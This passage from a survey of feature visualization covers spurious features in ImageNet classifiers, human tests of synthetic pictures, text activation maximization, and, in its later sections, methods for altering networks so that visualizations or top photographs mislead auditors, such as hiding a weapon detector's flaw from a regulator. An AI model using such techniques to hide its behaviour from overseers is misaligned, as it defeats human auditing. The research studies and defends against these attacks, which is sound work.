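One could test whether the photographs caused the association by retraining the network on the same number of dumbbell photographs, but with no arms in them, and generating the pictures again. Pomerleau did a test of this type when he repaired his driving network by altering the roadsides in its training images. Nguyen and colleagues also changed the training data, adding 9,000 of their fooling images to ImageNet as an extra class. When they repeated the search on the retrained network, the median confidence fell from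 88.1% to 11.7%.

### Tests on ImageNet classifiers

Researchers have since run several such tests on ImageNet classifiers. They look for spurious features, which often appear with an object but aren't part of it, and which the classifier has learned to use. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) started with generated pictures, as Google's engineers had, but then checked their suspicions on real photographs.

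The researchers split each class score into components, which are combinations of units that capture how the training photographs of the class differ from one another. For each of ten components per class, they generated a picture from a plain grey image and showed it to a person beside the five training photographs with the highest values for that component, along with heat maps. The person marked the component as spurious if the picture and the photographs consistently showed something other than the class object and the heat maps highlighted that feature. Labelling all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours and, after a second person's check, yielded 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

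One picture generated for "hummingbird" showed a bird feeder and no bird. The researchers found photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Some of these had bees on the feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Yet only 15% of the hummingbird training photographs show the feeder, and another 15% show part of it. So a classifier can learn to rely on something that most of the training photographs lack, and arms in a generated picture are weak evidence that every dumbbell photograph contained an arm.

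Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set of such photographs, with 75 for each of 100 classes. Dumbbell is one of those classes, so something other than a dumbbell can lead classifiers to that label. This makes the engineers' suspicion more plausible, but it does not show that the feature is an arm.

The test set overstates how often these errors happen, because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had mislabelled. For three classes, they also collected ten photographs each without using a classifier to select them:

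| Class | What the photographs showed instead | Labelled as the class | Labelled as the class after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | Bird feeder | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Gondola | Buildings and canal | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Flagpole | US flag | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The researchers removed any amount that the spurious components added to the class score and left the rest of the network unchanged. Errors fell in all three classes, so those components caused at least part of the effect. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary test photographs dropped only from 57.4% to 56.8%. Ten photographs per class is a small sample, but it avoids the selection problem of the larger set.

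The "puck" class comes closest to what Google's engineers imagined. One otherwise accurate classifier gave this label to every "puck" photograph in the test set, although none contained a puck. Neuhaus and colleagues explain that in ImageNet's photographs the puck is tiny or not visible, while the hockey players and the edge of the rink take up most of the picture. They conclude that the classifier never learned the object. That may be right, but they did not test the classifier on pucks without these surroundings.

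Other work supports the idea that small objects are part of the problem. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi identified 15 ImageNet classes with very strong spurious features and found that the objects in those classes were smaller and less central than in an easier comparison set. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) report in *Corner Cases* that biases in the size and position of objects can affect how much a classifier relies on spurious features. A dumbbell usually takes up much less of a photograph than the person lifting it.

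Photographs with and without a given feature usually differ in other ways too. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) avoids this problem by adding a transparent watermark to existing ImageNet validation photographs and changing nothing else. The experiment showed that a wide range of classifiers, including large recent ones, relied on watermarks as a sign of the class "carton".

The evidence that training photographs cause such habits is less direct. Neuhaus and colleagues found that classifiers of different designs shared many of the same spurious features, which they attribute to the shared training set. They also examined classifiers first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. They scored classifiers on how often they gave real members of a class a higher probability than photographs with only the spurious feature, where 1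 means always and 0.5 is chance. One design averaged 0.850 with ordinary training and 0.917 with the larger collection added. The extra labels may explain the improvement, but so may the many other new photographs in the larger collection. Classifiers trained on it still had trouble telling a flag from a flagpole.

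## Visualizing one unit at a time, and testing the pictures on people

Two of the engineers who introduced DeepDream later worked out how to make a clear picture for a single unit instead of a whole layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, did this for every channel of InceptionV1 and argued that such pictures can show what a unit responds to in ways that photographs cannot. Google Research's short post announcing the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes a progression over successive layers from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects. Three years later, researchers began to test whether people could use the pictures to predict how a unit behaves.

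### From a layer to a unit

Olah and colleagues list several targets for activation maximization: one neuron at one position in the picture, a whole channel, a whole layer (the DeepDream objective) or the score for a class. They made most of their pictures with the channel objective, which averages the activations of one filter over all positions.

Maximizing a single neuron can give a different picture from maximizing its whole channel, even though the filter is the same. For example, suppose a strip has four pixels with values from 0 to 5, and a filter computes max(0, left pixel − right pixel) at each of the three neighbouring pairs. The best strip for the neuron at the first pair begins 5, 0, and the other two pixels make no difference. The best strip for the channel, which covers all three pairs, is 5, 0, 5, 0. A channel picture therefore tends to repeat a pattern wherever it fits, while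 a neuron picture shows it once. The DeepDream objective would add the squared activations of every other filter in the layer, so its picture would mix their patterns.

### Removing the noise

The smoothness penalties that earlier researchers used to reduce noise also weaken real edges. Olah and colleagues instead described each picture as a sum of waves, from broad ones that vary slowly across it to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Their program adjusts the strength of each wave, not the value of each pixel. It scales the waves so that the same adjustment changes a broad wave much more than a fine one, because broad waves are usually stronger in photographs. For colour, it adjusts combinations of red, green and blue that vary independently in the training photographs.

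Two pixels can show the effect. Their values can be written as x1 = 3u + v and x2 = 3u − v, where u sets the brightness they share and v sets the contrast between them. The factor of 3 is there because neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. At (2, 1), the output y of the small network has the gradient (4, −2), so a gradient step in the pixel values brightens x1 and darkens x2. The gradient for u is 3 × (4 − 2) = 6, and the gradient for v is 4 + 2 = 6. A gradient step in u and v therefore changes x1 in proportion to 3 × 6 + 6 = 24 and x2 in proportion to 3 × 6 − 6 = 12, which brightens both. Either step raises y if it is small enough, but the second gives a smoother picture.

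The hidden unit h1 depends only on contrast. Its gradient is (1, −1), so the gradient for u is zero and the new step points the same way as the old one. The method therefore resists fine patterns but lets them grow when the unit's gradient consistently points toward them. Unlike a smoothness penalty, it leaves the best input for h1 at (5, 0), but it can change which of several peaks the search reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior.

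The 2017 program also transforms the picture randomly at each of its 2,560 steps. DeepDream only shifts the picture before each step, whereas the 2017 program shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Noise that activates a unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place loses its effect under these changes, but an eye or a curve still activates the unit.

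Stronger constraints make more realistic pictures. Nguyen and colleagues describe searching over the 4,096 numbers that a second network, trained to generate photographs, takes as input. The results have natural colours and whole objects, but they closely resemble the real photographs that activate the unit most. Olah and colleagues warn that with such a constraint it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the generator.

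### Several pictures for one unit

Since one picture may show only some of the things that activate a unit, Olah and colleagues produce several pictures I₁, I₂ and so on together, and reward them for differing:

maximize Σ h(Iₐ) − μ Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b)

The first sum adds up the unit's activation h over all the pictures. The second runs over all pairs of different pictures, and μ sets how much their similarity counts. G is a table with an entry for every pair of channels in a layer. Each entry is the product of the two channels' activations at each position, summed over all positions, so G records which channels are active together but not where in the picture. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two tables are proportional and lower otherwise.

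One unit's ordinary picture showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The varied pictures included some without eyes and one with upward curves, so Olah and colleagues revised their interpretation to fur texture. Photographs that activated the unit broadly supported this interpretation, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. Another unit's pictures contained cats, foxes and cars. No single description fits that unit, and the researchers concluded that individual units may not be the right parts to study. The diversity term can also add unrelated details, including eyes, because it pushes the pictures to differ.

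### Causes and companions

Photographs that strongly activate a unit don't show which part of the image it responds to. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the unit may be responding to a bird or to the branch it sits on. If the two usually appear together, more photographs may not help. An optimization search that starts from noise should produce a branch only if the branch raises the activation. Olah and colleagues give this as their main argument for optimization: "it separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes."

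The argument is sound for an ideal search, but an actual picture also contains the effects of its constraints, and someone has to interpret it correctly. It also shows an extreme. Knowing which input activates a unit most says little about an ordinary photograph that activates it half as much, and Olah and colleagues accept that photographs have the advantage there, because one can collect them at every level of activation. (Networks that someone has altered to give false pictures are a separate problem.)

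### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much people learn from the pictures. Each trial concerned one channel of InceptionV1. Participants saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activations, which made the task as easy as possible. The reference images were either synthetic pictures made with the 2017 method or ImageNet photographs. In a control condition, participants saw no reference images.

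Ten people familiar with image networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With synthetic pictures, they chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials. With photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, they reached 92 ± 2%. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic pictures, and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds sooner on average.

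The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without expertise, and 80 channels. With the same 18 reference images per trial, accuracy was 72 ± 4% for synthetic pictures and 91 ± 3% for photographs. Experts did no better than the others. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the gap was smaller, with 64% accuracy for synthetic pictures and 73% for photographs. The first experiment also included nine channels the researchers had picked for their clear pictures. Accuracy on these was not significantly higher than on randomly chosen ones, so published examples are probably not much easier to use than the rest.

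In this task, synthetic pictures tell people something about a unit, but less than photographs do. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that reference photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. They reply that such explanations are meant to predict how units behave on natural inputs, which is a fair defence of the task. But the task doesn't test the argument about causes, because someone whose references all show birds on branches can pick the new photograph of a bird on a branch without knowing whether the bird or the branch activates the unit.

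### Predicting the effect of covering a patch

Comments on that experiment led the same group to design one in which the difference does matter. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) started with a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square of uniform colour covering part of the image. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy that activated the unit more. If one square covered a bird and the other a branch, for example, participants had to know which of the two the unit responded to in order to choose reliably.

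The study involved 323 crowdworkers and, for comparison, its two lead authors. The main analysis used 50 crowdworkers in each of five conditions, with 18 main trials per person:

| Reference images | Accuracy of crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthetic pictures | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic pictures, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66% to 67% |

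The abstract gives 68% for synthetic pictures, a difference too small to matter. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Two simple rules that use no information about the unit were each right about 63% of the time, nearly as often as people with references. One rule was to choose the copy in which the main object remained visible, and the other was to choose the copy in which the square hid less variation in colour and brightness.

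This is evidence against the practical value of the 2017 argument, but it does not refute it. If optimization conveyed causes much better than photographs, synthetic pictures should have had an advantage here, and they had none. However, the blurred photographs, which pointed directly to the important patch, did not help more either. The lead authors, who knew the task well, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points above the crowdworkers. A square of fixed size often cannot cover one feature without covering part of another, so the task may not have been sensitive enough to detect a modest difference between methods. Still, accuracy tended to rise when the two copies differed more in activation.

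### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

InceptionV1 is small and old, and there were reasons to expect larger networks to be easier to understand. A network with more units has less need for superposition, which means storing more features than there are units, so each unit might respond to fewer different things. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, checked this with the task from 2020. They tested 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million weights, in InceptionV1, to 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

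No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all the networks. Synthetic pictures helped less than photographs on every network where the researchers compared the two, and accuracy with them even seemed to fall as the networks became better classifiers. Part of that decline may come from the method for making the pictures, because researchers had tuned its settings mainly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but could not revisit every choice. A network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input gave significantly more useful synthetic pictures than an ordinary network of the same design, though photographs were still far better.

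More worryingly, accuracy fell when the researchers made the test photographs slightly less extreme. For two of the networks, they replaced the most extreme photographs with ones near the 99th percentile of activation and the corresponding low end. Accuracy dropped sharply with reference photographs and fell close to chance with synthetic pictures. The activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate cluster at the top, so the new photographs probably did not trigger a different kind of behaviour in the units. The 82% from 2020 thus seems to measure how well people recognize a unit's most extreme inputs, and is much weaker evidence about the photographs it usually processes.

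### Transformers and sparse features

Many recent image networks are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers and let information pass between all the patches. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no generally accepted way to visualize the units in these networks. They did not use an existing procedure because they thought one of its steps was hard to justify.

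In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied the 2017 approach, with its waves and random transformations, to a vision transformer and three convolutional networks, which use filters as InceptionV1 does. The transformer represents each patch of a picture as a list of numbers, and they treated one position in that list, across all patches, as the counterpart of a channel. For the class "ladybug", all four networks produced red and black spots, but the transformer's pictures were more abstract and diffuse, without clear outlines. The pictures for its early layers showed dots, lines and stripes. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the lack of outlines to the way transformers combine information from the whole picture. That is plausible, but the method may also suit transformers less well because it was developed for convolutional networks.

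Other researchers now visualize features instead of single units. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. The same search then works for a feature. In *SALVE* (2025), Flovik used it on a feature from a small image classifier, and the noise developed into round shapes and then into objects with the dimpled texture of golf balls. He had selected the feature because it was consistently active for golf balls, so the picture mainly confirmed an existing interpretation. He got stronger evidence by changing the classifier's weights. Strengthening the golf-ball feature changed the classifier's label for a photograph of a church and a golf ball from "church" to "golf ball".

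*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) offers a different solution to the problem of the bird and the branch. Two sparse features may be active in the same places on the same photographs even though one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. The method starts with a real photograph rather than noise, raises or lowers one feature inside a vision transformer, and uses another network to turn the altered activations back into a picture. The differences between the pictures indicate what the feature represents.

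They measured the benefit with a version of the prediction task, but with a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, in place of human participants. It had to say which of two similar photographs activated a feature more. For features of one transformer, DINOv3, its accuracy was:

| Material shown to the language model | Photographs of birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text description of the feature | 62.8% | 74.1% |
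| Photographs with high activations | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| High activations and altered pictures | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Photographs with high and low activations | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| High and low activations and altered pictures | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The altered pictures helped the language model by about two percentage points on birds, where categories differ in small details, and hurt it slightly on ImageNet. Adding ordinary photographs with low activations helped more on both. Borowski and colleagues had also found that people did better when they were shown images that barely activated the unit as well. Contrasting images that do and don't activate a feature seems to be useful whether or not a program generates them. No one has yet shown that people would benefit from the altered pictures as the language model did.

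### Dreaming in text

Activation maximization is harder for language models, which predict the next piece of a text. They divide text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and look up a fixed list of numbers for each token. Unlike a pixel's brightness, a token can't be changed slightly, so there is no text a small step from "cat" toward "dog". Researchers can still compute a gradient for the numbers, but following it usually leads to numbers that don't match any token.

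Suppose each token were represented by a single number e, with "cat" at 1 and "dog" at 4, and a unit's activation were max(0, 4 − 4·|e − 2|). Gradient ascent from 1.5 would lead to 2, where the activation is 4. No token is there, and at the nearest one, "cat", the activation is zero. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, report that earlier attempts to search this continuous space failed on the language model BERT, though there had been moderate success with a smaller model.

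Their own program changes whole tokens. It uses the gradient only to suggest replacements and then runs the model to find out what they do. They tested it on Pythia-12B, a language model with about 12 billion weights, as follows:

1. The program starts with eight random texts of 12 tokens each.
2. For every position in each text, it uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible token and keeps the 512 most promising.
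3. It makes 32 variants of each text, each with one token replaced by one from these lists.
4. It runs all 256 variants through the model, measures their actual scores and keeps eight for the next round.

It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one of the texts, which helps it escape dead ends. A search takes about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor.

Maximizing activation alone gives gibberish, the textual equivalent of noise in a picture. Thompson and colleagues therefore score a text t by

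L = f(t) − λ·H(t)

where f is the unit's activation and H is the text's average cross-entropy, a measure of how improbable the language model finds each token after the ones before it. The eight texts in step 4 are the best for eight different values of λ, from 0.1 to 10, so one search yields a range from fluent to strange. For one unit, a fairly natural text ending in "so for example" had an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. A garbled one ending in "example," had 10.16 and 8.16. With λ at 0.1 the garbled text wins, 9.34 to 6.99, and with λ at 1 the natural one wins, 3.86 to 2.00. For comparison, 12-token pieces of the Pile, a large text collection, average 3.7.

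Over 60 searches, this unit responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple". It also responded strongly to combinations like "ie for example", which people rarely write. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the unit may check for several phrases at once, each adding to the activation. They compared the results with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the search reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the dataset examples did. It can find rare triggers that a dataset scan might miss, and it takes less compute when only a few units are of interest. A scan takes less compute per unit when one pass covers thousands of them.

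However, the highest activation the searches found for the "example" unit ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, depending on the random starting texts. Many texts unrelated to examples also activated the unit at levels below 5, so the label describes only its strongest responses, much as the synthetic pictures described only the strongest responses of units in image networks. For another unit, in an earlier layer, the search produced a higher activation than any found in existing text. But its strongest triggers included technical words like "subsystem", numbered list items and the word "depending", and Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the unit does.

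## Networks altered to give false visualizations

The experiments with people tested how useful a unit's picture is in unaltered networks. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether the picture has to match the unit's behaviour. They altered two image classifiers so that the pictures changed completely but the networks classified photographs almost as before. They then looked for a similar mismatch in an unaltered network and proved a theorem about how little one can infer about a unit's other activations from its highest one.

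Geirhos and colleagues altered the networks partly because other researchers had proposed feature visualization as a tool for auditing AI systems, and a company might want to hide some of its network's behaviour from a regulator. They don't know whether this will become a realistic threat, and they present the alterations mainly as a proof of concept.

### A feather unit that shows a donut

The first alteration works because the images in an activation-maximization search look nothing like photographs, from the initial noise to the final picture, so a small network can learn to tell the two apart. Geirhos and colleagues trained one on about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and 472,500 synthetic images, many of them from unfinished searches. It classified 99.49% of new images correctly. Its output, E, is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image.

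They combined E with two existing units from the last layer of InceptionV1, the feather unit F and the donut unit D, and added three new units:

B = max(0, D − k·E)

C = max(0, F + k·E − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any activation of D or F. Because B and C cannot go below zero, E acts as a switch that lets only one of D and F through to A. With k = 100 and some invented activations, the circuit works like this:

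| Input | E | D | F | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Image from a search | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

For both photographs, A has the same activation as the feather unit. During a search, A has the same activation and gradient as the donut unit, so the search produces a donut. Someone who relied on this donut image would conclude that A detects donuts, although it does not respond to them in photographs.

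Geirhos and colleagues copied this circuit for every unit in the last layer and gave each unit the picture belonging to the unit 100 places away. With all the last-layer pictures changed, InceptionV1's top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which its highest-scoring label is correct, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. The loss comes from photographs that the switch misclassifies as synthetic images. Even on photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the altered network chose the same label as the original 98.62% of the time. In another version, they replaced D with a filter whose weights stored the Mona Lisa, and the search produced that painting.

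### Identical pictures from 512 units

The second alteration needs no classifier. It uses the fact that synthetic pictures usually produce much higher activations than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, by adding a term to a unit's normal activation y:

new activation = y + max(0, s − t)

Here s is the response of an added filter, and t is a threshold high enough that s does not exceed it for photographs, so the added term is zero for all of them. The filter combines the unit's own weights with a strong unrelated pattern. As the search raises y, it tends to raise s as well, and once s passes t, the unrelated pattern dominates the picture.

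Visualizing all 512 units in one layer of the altered ResNet-50 produced nearly identical pictures, and the network lost no accuracy. It gave the same label as the original for each of 10,000 photographs from a newer test set. The method worked slightly less well on a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs, because synthetic pictures and photographs produced more similar activations there. The researchers had to lower the threshold, and accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%.

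### Comparing pictures with photographs in an unaltered network

Both alterations make a network process synthetic images differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues asked whether an unaltered network does this too. They reasoned that if a visualization for "cat" explains how InceptionV1 recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats.

They tested pictures for units in the last layer, because each of those units has a known class. For every layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations produced by two images, which were either two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, or a photograph and a synthetic picture of the same class. They then rescaled these correlations so that same-class photographs scored 1 and different-class photographs scored 0. Suppose the correlations in some layer were 0.50 for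 same-class photographs, 0.30 for different-class photographs and 0.32 for photographs paired with synthetic pictures. The rescaled score for the synthetic pictures would be (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

The synthetic pictures scored close to zero through about the first two thirds of InceptionV1. In those layers, a synthetic picture of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of airplanes or pizza were. The score rose in the last third, as expected, because the search maximizes a unit at the end of the network. The test covered ten randomly chosen classes with ten pictures each, and two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

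An ordinary change of dataset is not enough to explain the result. The researchers recalculated the same-class and different-class baselines with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains none of ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, same-class photographs from these collections were still much more alike than the synthetic pictures were to photographs. However, the synthetic pictures may be much further from ImageNet than either collection is, so they might still score badly because they are unfamiliar.

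Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images." That conclusion is too broad for a test of class pictures made with one method for one network. The correlation also compares activations position by position, so a picture with ears all over it could score low even if it activated the same ear-detecting channels as a photograph with two ears near the centre. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a class picture as a record of the steps the network takes to label a photograph.

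A high score would not prove that a picture is right, either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photos of cows all show grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, but a viewer might wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows.

### Why the highest and lowest points are not enough

At best, activation maximization finds the input that produces a unit's highest activation and, when run in reverse, the input that produces its lowest. The theorem concerns how well someone who knows these two inputs and their activations could predict the unit's activation for any other input.

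Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 1, perhaps the strength of a feather pattern. Two units could compute these functions, simplified from a pair in the proof:

f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

g(x) = min(1, 2x)

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| g(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both f and g are lowest at x = 0, where they equal 0, and highest at x = 1, where they equal 1. (Each also has a flat stretch where other inputs tie with one of these extremes, but a very slight tilt would remove the ties.) Someone who knows only the extremes cannot tell f from g, although at x = 0.5 f is 0 and g is 1. Any prediction for that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Always predicting the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations does equally well, and it doesn't require looking at the pictures.

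The theorem extends this argument to whole classes of functions. For almost any function in such a class, and any rule for turning its extremes into predictions, the class contains a function with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the full range. A neural network can compute both f and g, so knowing that the function is a neural network does not help. Geirhos and colleagues also examined what happens when one knows more about the function, or only wants to predict whether a value is nearer the highest or the lowest:

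| What one knows about the function | Can one reliably predict its value, even approximately? | Can one reliably predict which extreme it is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimize its average error | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex, so its graph never bends downward | No | No |
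| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Even linear functions with several inputs can share a minimum point and a maximum point but differ elsewhere. Take the functions x1 and 1 − x2, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. This is partly due to the limits on the inputs. When each input has its own limit, the search for the input that maximizes a linear function ends at a corner, which shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. If the search instead fixes the length of the whole input vector, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, the best input is proportional to the weights and reveals their relative sizes. Geirhos and colleagues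 acknowledge that constraints on the search could make linear functions predictable in this way, but a deep network is not linear.

### How often the worst case occurs

A "no" in the table means that nobody can guarantee a good prediction, not that predictions usually fail. People have used synthetic pictures to predict activations better than chance, and Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction in this. A person's way of reading the pictures may work for some units and fail for others with the same extremes, and there is no known way to tell in advance which units those are.

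How often training produces the misleading kind is an open question. A network can easily compute functions as simple as f and g. People's accuracy also drops on less extreme photographs, as one would expect if a unit's maximum is a poor guide to its middle range.

Geirhos and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in 84 units of InceptionV1 whose visualizations had already been tested on people. They started searches from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. People did better with units whose gradient turned less at the start, which fits the theorem's implication that simpler functions are easier to predict. The correlation was modest, at −0.36, and a second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, was unrelated to people's performance. The researchers consider the result preliminary.

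### Photographs as a second source of evidence

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods, such as examining photographs from a dataset. Olah and colleagues had given similar advice. Comparing the visualization with photographs would expose the false feather unit, because the visualization would show a donut while the photographs that activated the unit most would show feathers.

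Looking only at the top photographs solves just part of the problem, since two units can share the ten photographs that activate them most and respond differently to everything else. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes a better procedure, which divides the range from zero to a feature's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and samples photographs at random from each. The samples include photographs from the middle of the range, which are needed to tell two such units apart.

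Photographs can mislead too if someone has altered the network. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (*Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, 2023) continued training AlexNet to change which photographs activated its units most while keeping its outputs the same. In one experiment, they lowered the activations of the original top ten photographs for every channel in a layer. Other photographs took their place, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In another, they moved photographs of goldfish to the top for many channels.

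The synthetic pictures barely changed in these experiments. One still suggested cats when most of the top photographs showed goldfish, so comparing the two would have raised suspicion. The channels in the goldfish experiment also kept much of their original ranking of photographs, so sampling from the whole range of activations would probably have shown more of their normal behaviour than the top ten did.

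The same paper shows why someone might want to do this. The researchers chose units for which the most strongly activating photographs showed mostly people of one gender, and altered the units to make the mix more balanced. The classifier still treated men and women about as differently as before. An auditor who looked only at the photographs would have thought the network fairer than it was.

### False pictures without added parts

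The circuits that Geirhos and colleagues added are visible to anyone who inspects the network's structure. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided this by changing only the existing weights. They assume that the attacker knows roughly where the search for a visualization will start, such as near a plain grey image with some noise. The attacker then retrains the network so that the unit's gradient points toward a chosen target image anywhere along the route from the starting point to that image. Photographs lie away from this route, and a second training objective keeps the activations they produce close to the original values.

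On such a route, each step of a plain gradient search covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If the fraction is a tenth, about 35% of the distance is left after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. Bareeva and colleagues proved that the search reaches the target under these conditions. The proof doesn't cover the random shifts and rotations that researchers normally use, and results with those were less exact. When the target for ResNet-50's "wolf spider" unit was a photograph of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball, the altered network's visualization had the dog's eyes and spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the layout of the photograph. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%.

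They also deliberately trained a weapon detector to label assault rifles as harmless. Normally, a picture of the feature for assault rifles would help an auditor discover this flaw. After the attack, the picture showed a penguin, but the feature still distinguished assault rifles from other images just as well as before.

Bareeva and colleagues propose checking the real images that activate a feature most. For the weapon detector, the top 100 images before and after the attack had an overlap of 0.84 (the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either). None of them showed a penguin, so an auditor would have noticed the mismatch with the false picture. For the "wolf spider" unit, the overlap was only 0.56, and the top image after the attack was a Dalmatian, so checking that image alone would have seemed to confirm the false picture.

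This defence works only if the attacker leaves the ranking of real images mostly intact. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, changed the synthetic pictures and the top photographs together. Their method raises a unit's activation for chosen target images and anything very similar, so the search and the ranking of photographs both lead to those images. Agreement between the pictures and the photographs is then no longer reassuring. In their experiment on AlexNet, however, most channels in the altered layer ended up with the same pictures and photographs, which would make a careful auditor suspicious.

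They also tested whether one could detect the change by examining circuits, sets of connected units that together carry out one computation. The circuits they studied withstood this attack fairly well, but a second attack aimed at the circuits altered them.

All of these attacks require access to the network's weights. Researchers who trained a network themselves therefore have little reason to worry about them, but a regulator who receives a network from a company does, because the company has that access. Geirhos and colleagues expect that once someone learns to detect one alteration, attackers will design another that avoids detection, so defences against specific alterations may not be enough.

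### Matching photographs instead of maximizing activation

Geirhos and colleagues suggest making visualizations more reliable by either designing networks with simpler, more predictable units or abandoning activation maximization. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes the second approach. Its program starts with reference photographs, chosen either from a class or from those that strongly activate a hidden unit. It then searches for a picture whose activations in several layers are distributed similarly to those of the photographs.

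It does this by sorting. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions in the reference photographs are typically 0, 1 and 6 in ascending order, and the current picture produces 4, 9 and 5. The program matches the two sets by rank, so the targets for the three positions are 0, 6 and 1. A picture that repeats the same ear everywhere has too many high activations, so the search removes some of the ears. Görgün and colleagues report that people found the resulting pictures easier to understand than those from earlier methods.

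VITAL brings the pictures' activations closer to those of photographs, but this doesn't guarantee a high score on Geirhos and colleagues' check, because VITAL ignores the positions of the values it matches within a channel and the check compares values position by position. A high score would also mean less for a method that uses photographs as its target, since the picture could copy the cow along with the grass. To avoid such additions, Görgün and colleagues can use an input-attribution method to estimate how much each activation contributes to the unit under study, and weight the activations accordingly. The picture then also depends on the accuracy of that attribution method.

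## A chest X-ray classifier traced to its input pixels

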